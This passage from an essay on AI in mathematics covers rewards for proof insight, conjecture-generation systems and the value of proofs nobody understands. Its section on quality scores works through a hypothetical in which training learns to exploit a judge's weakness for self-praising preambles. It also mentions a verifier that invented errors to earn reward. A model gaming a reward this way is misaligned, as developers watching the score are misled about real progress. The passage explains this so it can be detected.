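The first term is the share of targets found, the second is the share of other words chosen by mistake, and the third is the share of guesses that are not on the board. With four targets, four other words, three right guesses and one wrong one, the reward is 3/4 − 1/4 − 0 = 0.5. Deshpande and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 230 steps and tested them on 23 measures of creativity and several sets of mathematical problems:

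| Model size | Creativity measures improved | AIME 2024, problems solved | AIME 2025, problems solved | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14 of 23 | 13 → 17 | 8 → 10 | 88.1% → 89.2% |
| 4 billion | 12 of 23 | 20 → 21 | 17 → 19 | 94.3% → 94.2% |
| 8 billion | 20 of 23 | 24 → 20 | 22 → 22 | 95.1% → 95.0% |

The mathematical gains did not accompany the gains in creativity. The largest model improved most consistently on the creativity measures, though by small amounts, and got no better at mathematics. The smaller models solved a few more contest problems but used a smaller variety of words. When asked for lists of unrelated words, the smallest model used only half as many different words as before.

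Each AIME has 30 problems, so some of these changes could be chance. Deshpande and colleagues also did not compare the game with other training of the same length, which might have helped the small models just as much. Many of their creativity scores came from a judge model, and the clue-giver's reward depended on what Gemini guessed. Connecting words is only loosely related to finding an idea that explains a theorem, and none of the mathematical tests measured the quality of the solutions.

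### How a quality score goes wrong

Suppose a developer does have a score for insight. The safest way to use it is to pay the bonus only for correct proofs:

R = c × (1 + w × s).

Here c is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, s is the quality score between 0 and 1, and w is its weight. If the bonus were simply added, as in c + w × s, a well-written but wrong proof would also earn some reward.

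For two correct proofs A and B, the earlier formula for ideal training now gives

q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B) × exp(w × (s(A) − s(B)) / β),

where p and q are again the probabilities before and after training and β is the strength of the KL penalty. In the tournament problem, the base model adds up the rounds 15 times as often as it uses elimination. Give elimination a score of 0.8 and adding the rounds 0.2, set w to 1, and choose β so that exp(1/β) is 100 as before. The last factor is then 100^0.6, or about 15.8, just enough to put elimination ahead. A good quality score can therefore do what a correctness reward cannot.

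Now suppose the judge has a weakness. It gives a perfect 1.0 to any correct proof that opens with a paragraph about its own deep insight, and the base model writes such a paragraph before adding the rounds once in 1,000 attempts. The table shows what happens with the same β, which is about 0.217, and with the weaker penalty of 0.04:

| Solution | Judge's score | Before training | After, β = 0.217 | After, β = 0.04 |
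|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rounds | 0.2 | 29.9% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Elimination | 0.8 | 2.0% | 48.1% | 11.9% |
| Adding the rounds, with boasting | 1.0 | 0.1% | 6.0% | 88.1% |
| Wrong | – | 68.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Average score of correct proofs | | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

With moderate training pressure, the score works well, and nearly half the attempts use elimination. With more pressure, the average score rises almost to its maximum while elimination falls back to 12%, so a developer who watched only the score would think the second run had gone better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

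The rare proof wins because training magnifies even small differences in score. The boasting proof scores only 0.2 higher than elimination, but with β at 0.04 this multiplies its relative probability by about 148. Lowering w limits both the damage and the benefit to elimination, since only the ratio of w to β matters for choosing between correct proofs. With the usual version of GRPO, a small w may not even help, since even a tiny bonus has its full effect when every attempt in a group is correct.

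Real proxies have similar weaknesses. Brute-force tactics exploit a length reward, and DeepSeek's verifier exploited its first reward by inventing errors. Researchers found both problems by measuring something the reward left out, which was checking time in the first case and whether the reported errors existed in the second. A developer who rewarded insight would similarly need new ratings during training from people who had no part in setting the reward, and would stop training when those ratings stopped improving. If a judge model checks correctness, c needs the same protection as s.

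### Asking for a better proof

Users can also ask for the kind of proof they want. This worked in the tests by Petrov and colleagues, though correctness often dropped somewhat. A prompt has no lasting effect on the model, and it lets a student ask for every step and an expert for only the main idea, whereas training on a reward gives everybody the same compromise.

Training a model works much better than just asking it when the aim is easy to measure. Gu and colleagues gave the same shortening task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading general model, without training it. In a single attempt, Gemini removed 24.3% of the length of the MiniF2F proofs. Their own small model removed 17.6% before it was trained for the task and 63.6% afterwards. Gemini reached 57.2% with the best of 32 attempts, so repeated asking closed much of the gap. On the longer PutnamBench proofs, Gemini removed 5.5% in one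 attempt, compared with 14.9% for the trained model.

A developer could run a similar comparison for insight, training one model on the insight score and only prompting another to write an illuminating proof. Mathematicians would then compare the models' correct proofs without knowing which model wrote them. If prompting worked as well as training, there would be little reason to risk using a flawed reward.

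## Can a machine learn which theorems are worth proving?

A model can be rewarded for a good proof only after somebody has chosen a statement to prove, as OpenAI did for its October release. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing good statements becomes a larger share of the work. *PatternMiner* (2026), which presents a system for generating conjectures, calls the coming problem "conjecture scarcity". The system proved a partial result about an open conjecture in algebra, and OpenAI settled the whole conjecture soon afterwards.

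Taste in choosing which statements to prove is harder to reward than correctness. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, point out that mathematics has no clear quantity to maximise. A program in a maze can learn a lot from being rewarded for each new place it reaches, but it would learn little mathematics from being rewarded for each new theorem, because few new theorems are interesting.

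### Correct trivia cost almost nothing

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, wrote a short script that produced and verified this equation:

Γ(1/2)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …).

The equation is a complicated way of writing 1 + 1 = 2. It looks impressive because it combines the gamma function Γ, the golden ratio φ and Riemann's zeta function. Γ(1/2)² equals π, so the first term is 1. Since e^(iπ) is −1, the first bracket is 1 too. The golden ratio satisfies φ² − φ = 1, and ζ(0) is −1/2, which makes the last factor 1. On the right, the sum is the natural logarithm of 2, so the exponential is 2.

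Ten expressions equal to 1 could fill the four places on the left in 10,000 ways. A proof checker would accept all 10,000 theorems, and a system that rewards new correct theorems would reward each one.

### What a perfect checker can and cannot do

*Flood and Harvest* studies how well any program could find valuable mathematics if it had a perfect proof checker. In its model, the valuable statements are a subset of the provable ones. The program, called the generator, has a list of candidates for this subset but is not told which one is correct. It sees only some of the valuable statements, one at a time, from the literature. After each, it writes a new statement of its own, which may be false, trivial (provable but not valuable) or valuable.

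The simplest theorem is that the checker does not help the generator learn which statements are valuable. If the same statements are provable under every candidate, the checker gives the same answers whichever candidate is right, so the generator can learn about value only from the literature. If the candidates differ about what is provable, the checker can rule out those inconsistent with its answers, but it cannot help any further.

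Whether the literature is enough depends on the candidates. The generator can reach a point where it proposes every valuable statement it has not yet seen, and nothing else, if and only if each candidate has a finite sample of statements that no strictly smaller candidate fully contains. This is Angluin's condition, from the theory of language learning.

The condition fails, for example, if there are infinitely many fields of mathematics and the valuable statements might be those of the first field, the first two, the first three and so on, or those of all the fields. If all the fields matter, any finite set of examples comes from only finitely many of them, so a smaller candidate set fits the examples equally well. The checker doesn't help because it accepts statements from every field.

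Li, Han and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that labelled examples of both valuable and worthless statements remove this obstacle for every list of candidates. A checker can identify invalid statements but not provable ones that are worthless, so a mathematician who rejects a correct but dull theorem provides a label that the checker can't.

The checker can ensure that the generator's unwanted outputs are trivial rather than false. Suppose the goal is to include every unseen valuable statement and nothing false, with trivial statements allowed. In this model, the generator can propose an infinite set of statements at once, so with a checker it can propose everything provable. That set includes every valuable statement and no false ones.

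This can be impossible without a checker. Consider a version of the example in which, if value stops at some field, all statements from later fields are false. A generator that has seen only the first ten fields can't tell whether statements from later fields are valuable and should be included, or false and should be left out. In the proof, an opponent repeats this dilemma with more and more fields, so every generator keeps failing.

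### How much trivia does a generator have to produce?

The paper's main theorem answers this question for a particular family of cases. There are two candidates for the set of valuable statements, a small set K and a larger set K′ that contains it, and all the statements in the literature come from K. If K′ is right, the literature includes only a share *a* of the valuable statements. If K is right, the extra statements in K′ are trivia. The generator receives the same literature in both cases.

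The measure of success is coverage, the share of all valuable statements that the generator eventually produces before they appear in the literature. If *a* = 0.6 and K′ is right, then out of a typical 1,000 valuable statements, 600 are in K and 400 are unrecorded.

An opponent decides the order in which the literature appears. It keeps publishing the earliest statement in K that nobody has yet produced, so the generator gets to at most about half of K first, or 300 statements. The result for the other 400 depends on how much trivia is allowed:

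| Trivia allowed | Statements from K | Unrecorded statements | Best coverage | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | 300 | 0 | 0.3 | *a*/2 |
| Infinitely many | 300 | 400 | 0.7 | 1 − *a*/2 |

If a generator may produce only finitely many trivia whichever candidate is right, it must eventually stop producing the extra statements, because they would all be trivia if K were right. It is given the same literature when K′ is right, so it stops then too and misses nearly all the unrecorded mathematics. Without this limit, it can keep producing extra statements forever and eventually reach every one. The 300 statements it still misses are already in the literature.

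The trivia can also become arbitrarily rare. Li, Han and colleagues describe a generator that works on K in most rounds and tries the wider set only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so at most 1,000 of its first million outputs are trivia. If K′ is right, none are, because the extra statements are valuable. The generator produces infinitely many trivia only if K is right, because it keeps trying the wider set in case K′ is right.

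### How far do the theorems apply to real mathematics?

The factor of one half comes entirely from the opponent's race with the generator, and mathematicians do not publish in an order designed to defeat a computer, so the exact values 0.3 and 0.7 have no direct meaning for a real system. The two candidates are also built so that the literature gives no hint about the unrecorded statements, whereas real papers give many hints about what else might matter. The paper contains a highly structured family in which a generator that eventually sees all the valuable statements as examples needs no trivia. For an arbitrary list of candidates, the method that occasionally tries a wider set guarantees coverage of only about 1 − *a*, or 0.4 in the example.

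The guarantees also hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the generator takes. A generator that tries extra statements only in square-numbered rounds needs at least a trillion outputs to reach a million unrecorded results, since the millionth square is a trillion. Trying them in every other round would take about two million outputs, but half of its output would be trivia if K were right. A user would care about this trade-off between delay and trivia, but the theorem distinguishes only between finite and infinite amounts of trivia.

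Finally, the model treats value as a fixed yes-or-no property, so the Riemann hypothesis and a minor lemma each count as one valuable statement. Carnahan and Mr Proof (2025) discussed on the Lean users' forum whether one could calculate exactly how interesting any lemma is. Scott Carnahan saw no evidence that interestingness is an objective quantity. Carnahan reported judging some results very differently from colleagues, and said these judgments even varied with what else Carnahan had read that day. If value shifts like this, the statements the generator should produce change too.

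The simplest theorem holds despite all three objections, because a verdict of "valid" carries no information about value, regardless of the order of publication or the deadline. But the theorem covers only the verdict. An accepted proof also has a length, uses certain earlier results and took some effort to find, and all of these might help indicate whether the result it proves matters. Several systems have tried to use such clues.

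### Rules written by hand

The best-known early attempt is AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis in the 1970s. AM explored elementary mathematics by defining new objects and operations, gathering data about them and making conjectures that connected them (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). It had 243 hand-written rules of thumb, some of which suggested what to try while others rated how interesting the results were. One kind of rule directed AM to extreme cases, such as numbers with unusually few divisors, which led it to the prime numbers. AM also came upon Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

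AM eventually stopped finding much of interest. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that this happened because it couldn't find powerful new rules for the fields it had opened up. They also credit part of its early success to Lisp, the programming language it stored its concepts in. Elementary mathematical ideas are short programs in Lisp, and a small change to one often gives another meaningful idea. If so, some of AM's apparent taste came from the language.

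Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat accepted their general point about reporting standards and admitted some sloppiness, but disputed most of the detailed criticisms. The evaluation was also weak by modern standards. It was mostly Lenat who decided which of AM's many products were discoveries, and someone who already knows about primes can easily recognise them in a program's output.

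HR, a later program by Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, replaced AM's large collection of rules with a few ways of building concepts and some explicit measures of interest. One measure, applicability, is the share of known cases that fit a concept. Four of the numbers from 1 to 10 are prime, so primality scores 0.4 over that range. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept, so a concept that takes four steps scores 0.25. Parsimony is higher for concepts with few inputs, productivity is higher for those that lead to many others, and novelty is based on comparing a concept's examples with those of other concepts. These measures are easy to inspect, but it isn't obvious that any of them matches what mathematicians find interesting.

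### Learning interest from a textbook

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests HR's measures. The program starts with a few definitions, builds new definitions and conjectures by fixed rules, and sends the conjectures to an automated prover. It uses a measure of interest to choose which concepts to develop. It earns 1 point for each item it finds from a list of 180 concepts and statements based on an introductory number theory textbook, and nothing for anything else. For a separate test on a finite field with 27 elements, the researchers listed 67 items.

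They also searched for better measures automatically. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote short programs that compute how interesting a concept is. The search kept the programs that led to the most items on the list and asked the model for new versions of them. This method is a form of FunSearch. Their own variant, EvoAbstract, also saves useful pieces of the best programs for later reuse. The table gives the average number of items found in runs of 60 seconds:

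| How the program chose what to develop | Starting from zero and counting | Starting from arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Measures written by GPT-4o in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best measure from FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
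| Best measure from EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Preferring simple concepts worked better than the mixture of HR's measures, and the learned measures worked better still. EvoAbstract's small lead when starting from arithmetic means little, because its results varied widely across only four runs.

The learned measures scored equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. When the program did reach primality, it had usually collected so many other concepts that it could do little with the new one. It also found few of the listed conjectures.

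The list provides a rule-checkable reward for taste, but it reflects only the judgment of people who have already sorted good ideas from bad. A valuable concept missing from the textbook would receive no reward. Because the same list was used to guide the search and grade its results, the scores do not show whether a learned measure would work in another field.

### Is interesting mathematics compressible?

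A measure that needs no list of approved answers would be more useful for finding new mathematics. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, propose measures based on how much definitions shorten mathematics. For example, writing 1,000 as a row of ones takes a thousand symbols, but writing it in place notation takes only four.

Aksenov and colleagues examined Mathlib and replaced every defined term with its definition until only basic symbols remained. The longest entry grew to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Expanded length grew exponentially with the number of layers of definitions beneath an entry, while ordinary length stayed roughly constant. They conclude that the mathematics people value lies where definitions compress well. However, they compared Mathlib only with abstract models, not with a measured collection of worthless theorems, so their data do not show that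 dull theorems compress any less.

They define two scores for a theorem:

taste = expanded length / ordinary length,

interest = length of proof / length of statement.

The taste score covers the statement and proof together, while the interest score divides the ordinary length of the proof by the ordinary length of the statement. A 20-symbol theorem with a 600-symbol proof therefore has an interest score of 30. This ratio is useful because a theorem with a short statement and a long proof, like Fermat's Last Theorem, is often a good one. But it can undervalue good theorems with short proofs, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which takes only a few lines to prove.

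Both scores are also easy to exploit. The disguised version of 1 + 1 = 2 would probably get a high taste score, because the gamma and zeta functions rest on many layers of definitions. For the interest score, Aksenov and colleagues give the example of the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. A few symbols can describe an enormous k, but any proof of the statement within the system is at least roughly √k symbols long. Choosing larger values of k can therefore raise the score without limit, although few mathematicians would care about each new case.

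To reduce this problem, Aksenov and colleagues suggest adapting PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages. An imaginary reader moves from each theorem to one of the results it uses, and sometimes jumps to another theorem, preferably one with high scores. Theorems that the reader visits often rank highly. The reader would never reach the disguised equation by following another theorem's proof, because no other proof would use it. But a valuable new theorem would have the same disadvantage until others built on it. The researchers did not compare any of these scores with mathematicians' judgments.

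### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Some systems choose problems by how often a model can solve them. This suits GRPO, which learns from a problem only when some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts, this happens 99% of the time if the model has a 1 in 2 chance of solving the problem on each attempt, 57% of the time if the chance is 1 in 10, and 8% of the time if it is 1 in 100. A system that prefers problems of medium difficulty therefore wastes less training.

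*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduces Minimo, an agent that starts from a set of axioms and learns both to pose challenging problems and to prove them. It uses its own prover to identify conjectures that are hard but still provable. However, Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that Minimo never goes beyond the definitions it starts with.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) pits two agents against each other. One proposes statements about mathematical data and gets its largest reward when a statement passes a threshold for provability. The other decides which data the first can see, and loses as much as the first wins. The first agent also gets a small bonus for longer statements, with length serving as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity.

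Difficulty is useful for choosing which theorems a prover should practice on, but it is a poor measure of a theorem's worth because it depends as much on the prover as on the theorem. A weak prover might solve the disguised version of 1 + 1 = 2 about half the time, which would make it ideal for training but still worthless as a theorem. A bonus for length would further encourage such disguises.

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman suggest rewarding usefulness instead. They would fix a natural class of problems, such as solving equations, and reward a system for how many it can solve. A new concept would count as useful if it made more of these problems solvable, and a checker could confirm the solutions. The reward would still miss concepts that matter elsewhere, and people would have to use their taste to choose the class.

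### Learning from what mathematicians single out

Newer systems often let a language model choose which theorems are worth proving. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), for example, a reviewing model scores each conjecture from 1 to 3 on interest, ambition and the need for new ideas. Such scores are useful only if they match what mathematicians value.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this agreement by looking at which theorems mathematicians had singled out in Mathlib. Some appear among the main results in a file's documentation, some are on curated lists, and some have a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff then tried to predict these choices from features of the statement and proof. The scores in the table are AUCs, the measure that Spangher and colleagues used, computed within each field, so guessing gives 0.5:

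| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof / length of statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| All features available at the time of proof | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Those features plus the language model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The ratio of proof to statement, much like the interest score of Aksenov and colleagues, does better than chance but worse than a combination of features. The best formula also gives higher scores to theorems that are new, rest on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several fields. For theorems, later use adds no information beyond these features, so a program could apply the formula as soon as it had a proof.

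Mathematicians also largely shared the same preferences. A single formula for all three kinds of choice scored 0.758 on main results, compared with 0.783 for a formula fitted to them alone. Since guessing scores 0.5, the single formula kept 91% of the improvement over guessing. It kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Separate formulas for fields such as algebra and probability did no better than a common one. Individual authors had stable preferences too, as Carnahan's remark would suggest, but these were small compared with the preferences they shared.

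On 1,418 research papers posted after the language models involved were released, both the features and the judge model were better at predicting which theorems authors would state in their introductions than they had been on older papers. Memory of famous papers therefore does not explain the results.

These findings are encouraging, but Mathlib contains only theorems that somebody already thought worth including. A generator has to reject far more theorems that nobody would write down. In Gangloff's closest test of this, a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. The formula ranked the original first in 62% of the groups of theorem and variants, compared with 26% for guessing. Most of this success came from the text before the theorem in its file, which led up to the original. Without that text, the formula ranked the original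 first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing, and it was close to chance on kinds of variant it had not trained on.

Definitions were harder to judge than theorems. Predictions of whether a file's documentation listed a definition as a main one scored 0.61 when based on the definition's features and 0.68 when based on its later use. This is a serious gap for a program meant to invent concepts, because it has to decide which to keep before anyone has used them.

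The formula would also be risky as a reward because a longer proof improves the ratio, so a model could raise its score by padding the proof. Gangloff measured how well the features predict choices that people had already made, when no model was being rewarded for them.

### Does taste depend on choosing for oneself?

Another argument is that a learner's control over its own exploration matters more than whether its reward can be checked. People acquire taste from feedback that is noisy, partial and often late, so the lack of a checkable reward can't be the whole obstacle. Training improves the judgments that a learner makes on the way to a result. If a developer picks the problem, a successful proof can reinforce the model's choice of method but not a choice of problem, which the model never made. The model also doesn't choose what it reads during next-word prediction, the longest stage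 of training.

Supporters of this view point to an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Two kittens saw much the same scenes, but one walked around while the other rode in a carriage that the first one moved. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. Similarly, in classrooms, students who struggle with a problem before a lesson often do better on new problems than students who hear the explanation first. Neither finding is about choosing research questions, so they are suggestive at best.

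The point about reinforcement is sound. GRPO changes the probability only of text that the model wrote, so a model that never writes its own questions gets no direct training in asking them. But control over exploration is not enough. AM chose what to explore and still ran out of interesting ideas, and the program of Tsoukalas and colleagues, which also had this freedom, accumulated empty statements about equality. Gangloff's formula learned a good deal about mathematicians' preferences without exploring, though ranking finished theorems is easier than deciding what to try next.

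An experiment modelled on the kitten study could separate the two influences. One copy of a model would choose its own problems, and another would receive the same problems in the same order, with the same rewards for solving them. Both would then propose new problems for mathematicians to judge without knowing which copy had written them. If the copy that chose its own problems proposed better ones, control would matter in its own right. That copy would still need feedback on its choices, and for a new definition the most informative feedback may come only after other people have used it for years.

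## What is lost if a proof is correct but nobody understands it?

A new theorem or definition becomes useful when other people take it up, and they can usually do more with it once they understand it. A proof used to come with at least some understanding, because its author had followed the argument. Now a model can write a proof that Lean accepts before anyone has followed it. Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. The answer matters for training because a correctness reward gives full credit to a proof that nobody can explain.

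### What theorems are for

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding and that theorems are a means to this. He compared a stockpile of theorems to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people new to computers often make and then find they did not want. He also thought that mathematical knowledge is held mainly by a community of mathematicians. One specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes and to an audience in an hour, while the written paper takes hours or days to read.

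Thurston wrote his essay in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he never fully published the proof of one of his great results. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this. He was defending ideas that lacked a complete written proof, but AI can now produce a complete proof without giving mathematicians ideas they can share. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician as able as Thurston should not generalise from his own needs. Their reply is a fair defence of careful written proofs, but it does little to defend a proof that no reader can follow.

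David Bessis applies a similar view to AI in *The fall of the theorem economy*, arguing that mathematicians have always given credit for the wrong thing. He gives the example of one of his own theorems, which was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. Bessis considers the definitions the better work, although they earn "zero points" under the profession's unwritten rules.

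The story also shows why mathematicians count theorems. By settling the conjecture, Bessis gave others good evidence that his definition was powerful. Proving a hard theorem was a reasonable sign of a new idea as long as people could rarely do it without one.

### Can a proof have value before anyone understands it?

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness is not enough to make a proof valuable, because the theorem may be dull or the argument unreadable. They also argue that an incorrect argument can be valuable. Henri Poincaré, for example, wrongly claimed that a certain test always identifies the three-dimensional sphere. His discovery of a counterexample led to the Poincaré conjecture, which guided a century of work in topology.

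They conclude that a sound AI proof of a difficult conjecture would be "of no value at all" except through the thinking it prompts in mathematicians. They accept that AI can be a useful assistant and perhaps a good teacher. But even then, they think the contribution is what the mathematician makes of the text, which they consider sterile in itself.

This standard does not separate AI from people as sharply as they suggest, because a human author's paper also does nothing for the community until somebody reads it. The difference is that the human author usually understood the proof, so at least one person can explain it, answer questions and build on it.

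The claim that an unread proof has no other value is also too strong. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from its standard estimate by less than

√x × log x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. Since November 2026 anyone can use this bound without the "if", and without reading a line of the Riemann proof. Weatherall and Wolfson could reply that the value still comes from people who use the bound. But those people need to understand only the statement of the hypothesis, not its proof. They themselves allow that one can argue for the value of merely knowing that a theorem is true, because other proofs may rely on it.

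The Oxford mathematician András Juhász thinks mathematicians should aim to enlarge public knowledge, whoever finds it (Proofs and Prompts, *AI and Mathematics*, 2026). He argues that cancer researchers would not refuse a cure because a machine had found it, so mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems should explain how that benefits the public.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument against a ban, but it does not show that understanding is optional. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, but many theorems are used only by mathematicians, who want the method as well as the result. Juhász's argument also depends on people understanding the proof, since it assumes that the model writes one they can read, study and generalise.

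### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians faced an opaque proof in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a large computer calculation to prove the four colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour.

The strategy is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours, because one could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour its neighbours do not use. Appel and Haken compiled a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in any smallest map needing five colours. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements can appear in such a map, for a similar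 reason. But a reader who asks why the list works can be told only that every case passed.

Later work made the proof more certain and somewhat simpler. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 arrangements, still using a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005 using the proof checker now called Rocq. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the projects that show how far formal checking can reach, though with a lot of expert effort.

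So the proof became less opaque, but mathematicians gained more certainty than understanding. That fits Thurston's view that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the result. The theorem was useful in the meantime. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to prove the next case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a general statement about colouring networks.

Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem explained more than Appel and Haken's calculation did. He published it in 1879, and nobody found the error for eleven years. His method of swapping two colours along a chain of countries can still be used to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken used it too. This is good support for Weatherall and Wolfson's claim that a failed proof can be valuable.

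The proof of the four color theorem is only a partly reassuring precedent for AI proofs. Appel and Haken understood their strategy and could describe exactly what the computer had checked. A long proof written by a model may come without such an explanation, so readers may not know whether it contains a simple idea or only a long series of cases.

### What has to happen after someone finds a proof?

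Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides the life of a solution into five stages:

| Stage | What it adds | What Tao expects from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A proof | Much faster progress |
| Verification | Confidence that the proof is correct | Much faster progress, especially with proof checkers |
| Exposition | A clear account that relates the result to earlier work | Mixed results so far, with considerable improvement likely |
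| Acceptance | Referees, publication, and mathematicians who absorb the result into their own work | Useful filters, but no replacement for people |
| Canonicalisation | The best proof in its natural generality, as textbooks teach it | Least help of all |

Rule-checkable rewards act directly on generation and verification. This would have mattered less in the past, because the goals of mathematics tended to advance together. A team that solved a hard problem usually developed a technique, which attracted students and ended up in textbooks. The number of problems solved could therefore serve as a proxy for progress on the other goals. Tao warns that, under Goodhart's law, optimizing hard for this one measure may break its connection to the others.

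Tao gives two reasons to expect this from AI. Companies have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to advertise, and generative models tend to produce output that looks satisfactory whether or not it has the quality people wanted. The second reason applies less to formal proofs, because Lean rejects proofs that only look right. But a formal proof can be correct and still lack the other benefits that mathematicians used to get along with a correct proof.

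Rewarding clear writing might not close that gap. Tao complains that current models dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the novel ones, but he also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. Tao learned a great deal by struggling with the papers of the analyst Jean Bourgain. Training with a judge model that rewards easy reading could teach models to leave out signs of difficulty.

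Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification. The word "incomplete" is odd here because the argument has no gaps. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) separates the issues better by saying that the formal certificate settles whether a statement is true, while the community decides whether it "is yet mathematics".

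### How much of the October release have people digested?

There seems to be no overall count of how many of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release people have explained, simplified or extended. About half the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In November, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) said mathematicians around the world were still trying to digest the results.

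In the widest survey so far, *What the Machine Invented*, Ying Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of results for lemmas, constructions and methods that others might reuse. Xie tries to separate new ideas from familiar ones but treats the judgments of novelty as provisional. The survey catalogues ideas to study but does not show that specialists have absorbed them.

Progress was much faster on another of OpenAI's October results, about matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. The exponent ω is the lowest power of n that fast methods can approach, and OpenAI proved that it is at most 9/4. By the end of November, outside researchers had published at least four new accounts of the proof.

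*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a better bound. OpenAI's argument had shown that fast methods exist without constructing one, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied the construction. This construction follows the pattern of Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2 × 2 blocks with 7 multiplications instead of 8, giving an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The new recipes use larger blocks, and their exponents come arbitrarily close to 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) then gave a simpler proof that avoids one of the original's more abstract tools.

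A further version, *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), makes it possible to see where the number 9/4 comes from. Multiplying two polynomials with p coefficients each takes 2p − 1 multiplications, for example 3 when p is 2. One can make many such products do the work of a matrix multiplication. Let ν be, roughly, the amount of schoolbook matrix work that each polynomial product can do. Schoolbook work of ν = n³ costs at least about n^ω = ν^(ω/3) multiplications, so

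ν^(ω/3) ≤ 2p − 1.

The harder part of the proof shows that ν is at least p^(4/3). Putting this in gives

p^(4ω/9) ≤ 2p − 1

for every p. If ω were larger than 9/4, the power on the left would be larger than 1, and the left side would overtake the right for large p. So ω is at most 9/4.

The Komlós conjecture, which was not part of OpenAI's release, went through similar stages. The conjecture is that the vectors in any list, if each has length at most 1, can be given plus or minus signs so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant, whatever the number of dimensions. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts how an AI research agent found a technical proof that used heavy machinery. Afonso Bandeira wrote a simplified version without much of that machinery, and Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof. Others worked on the limits of the result, and Kintali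 proved that no constant can also bound all the running totals.

These cases show that an unwieldy AI proof can become a clear one within weeks or months. They are probably not typical, because both problems were famous and had active communities of experts. An obscure result may go unread for much longer, as many human papers do.

### Can models do the explaining?

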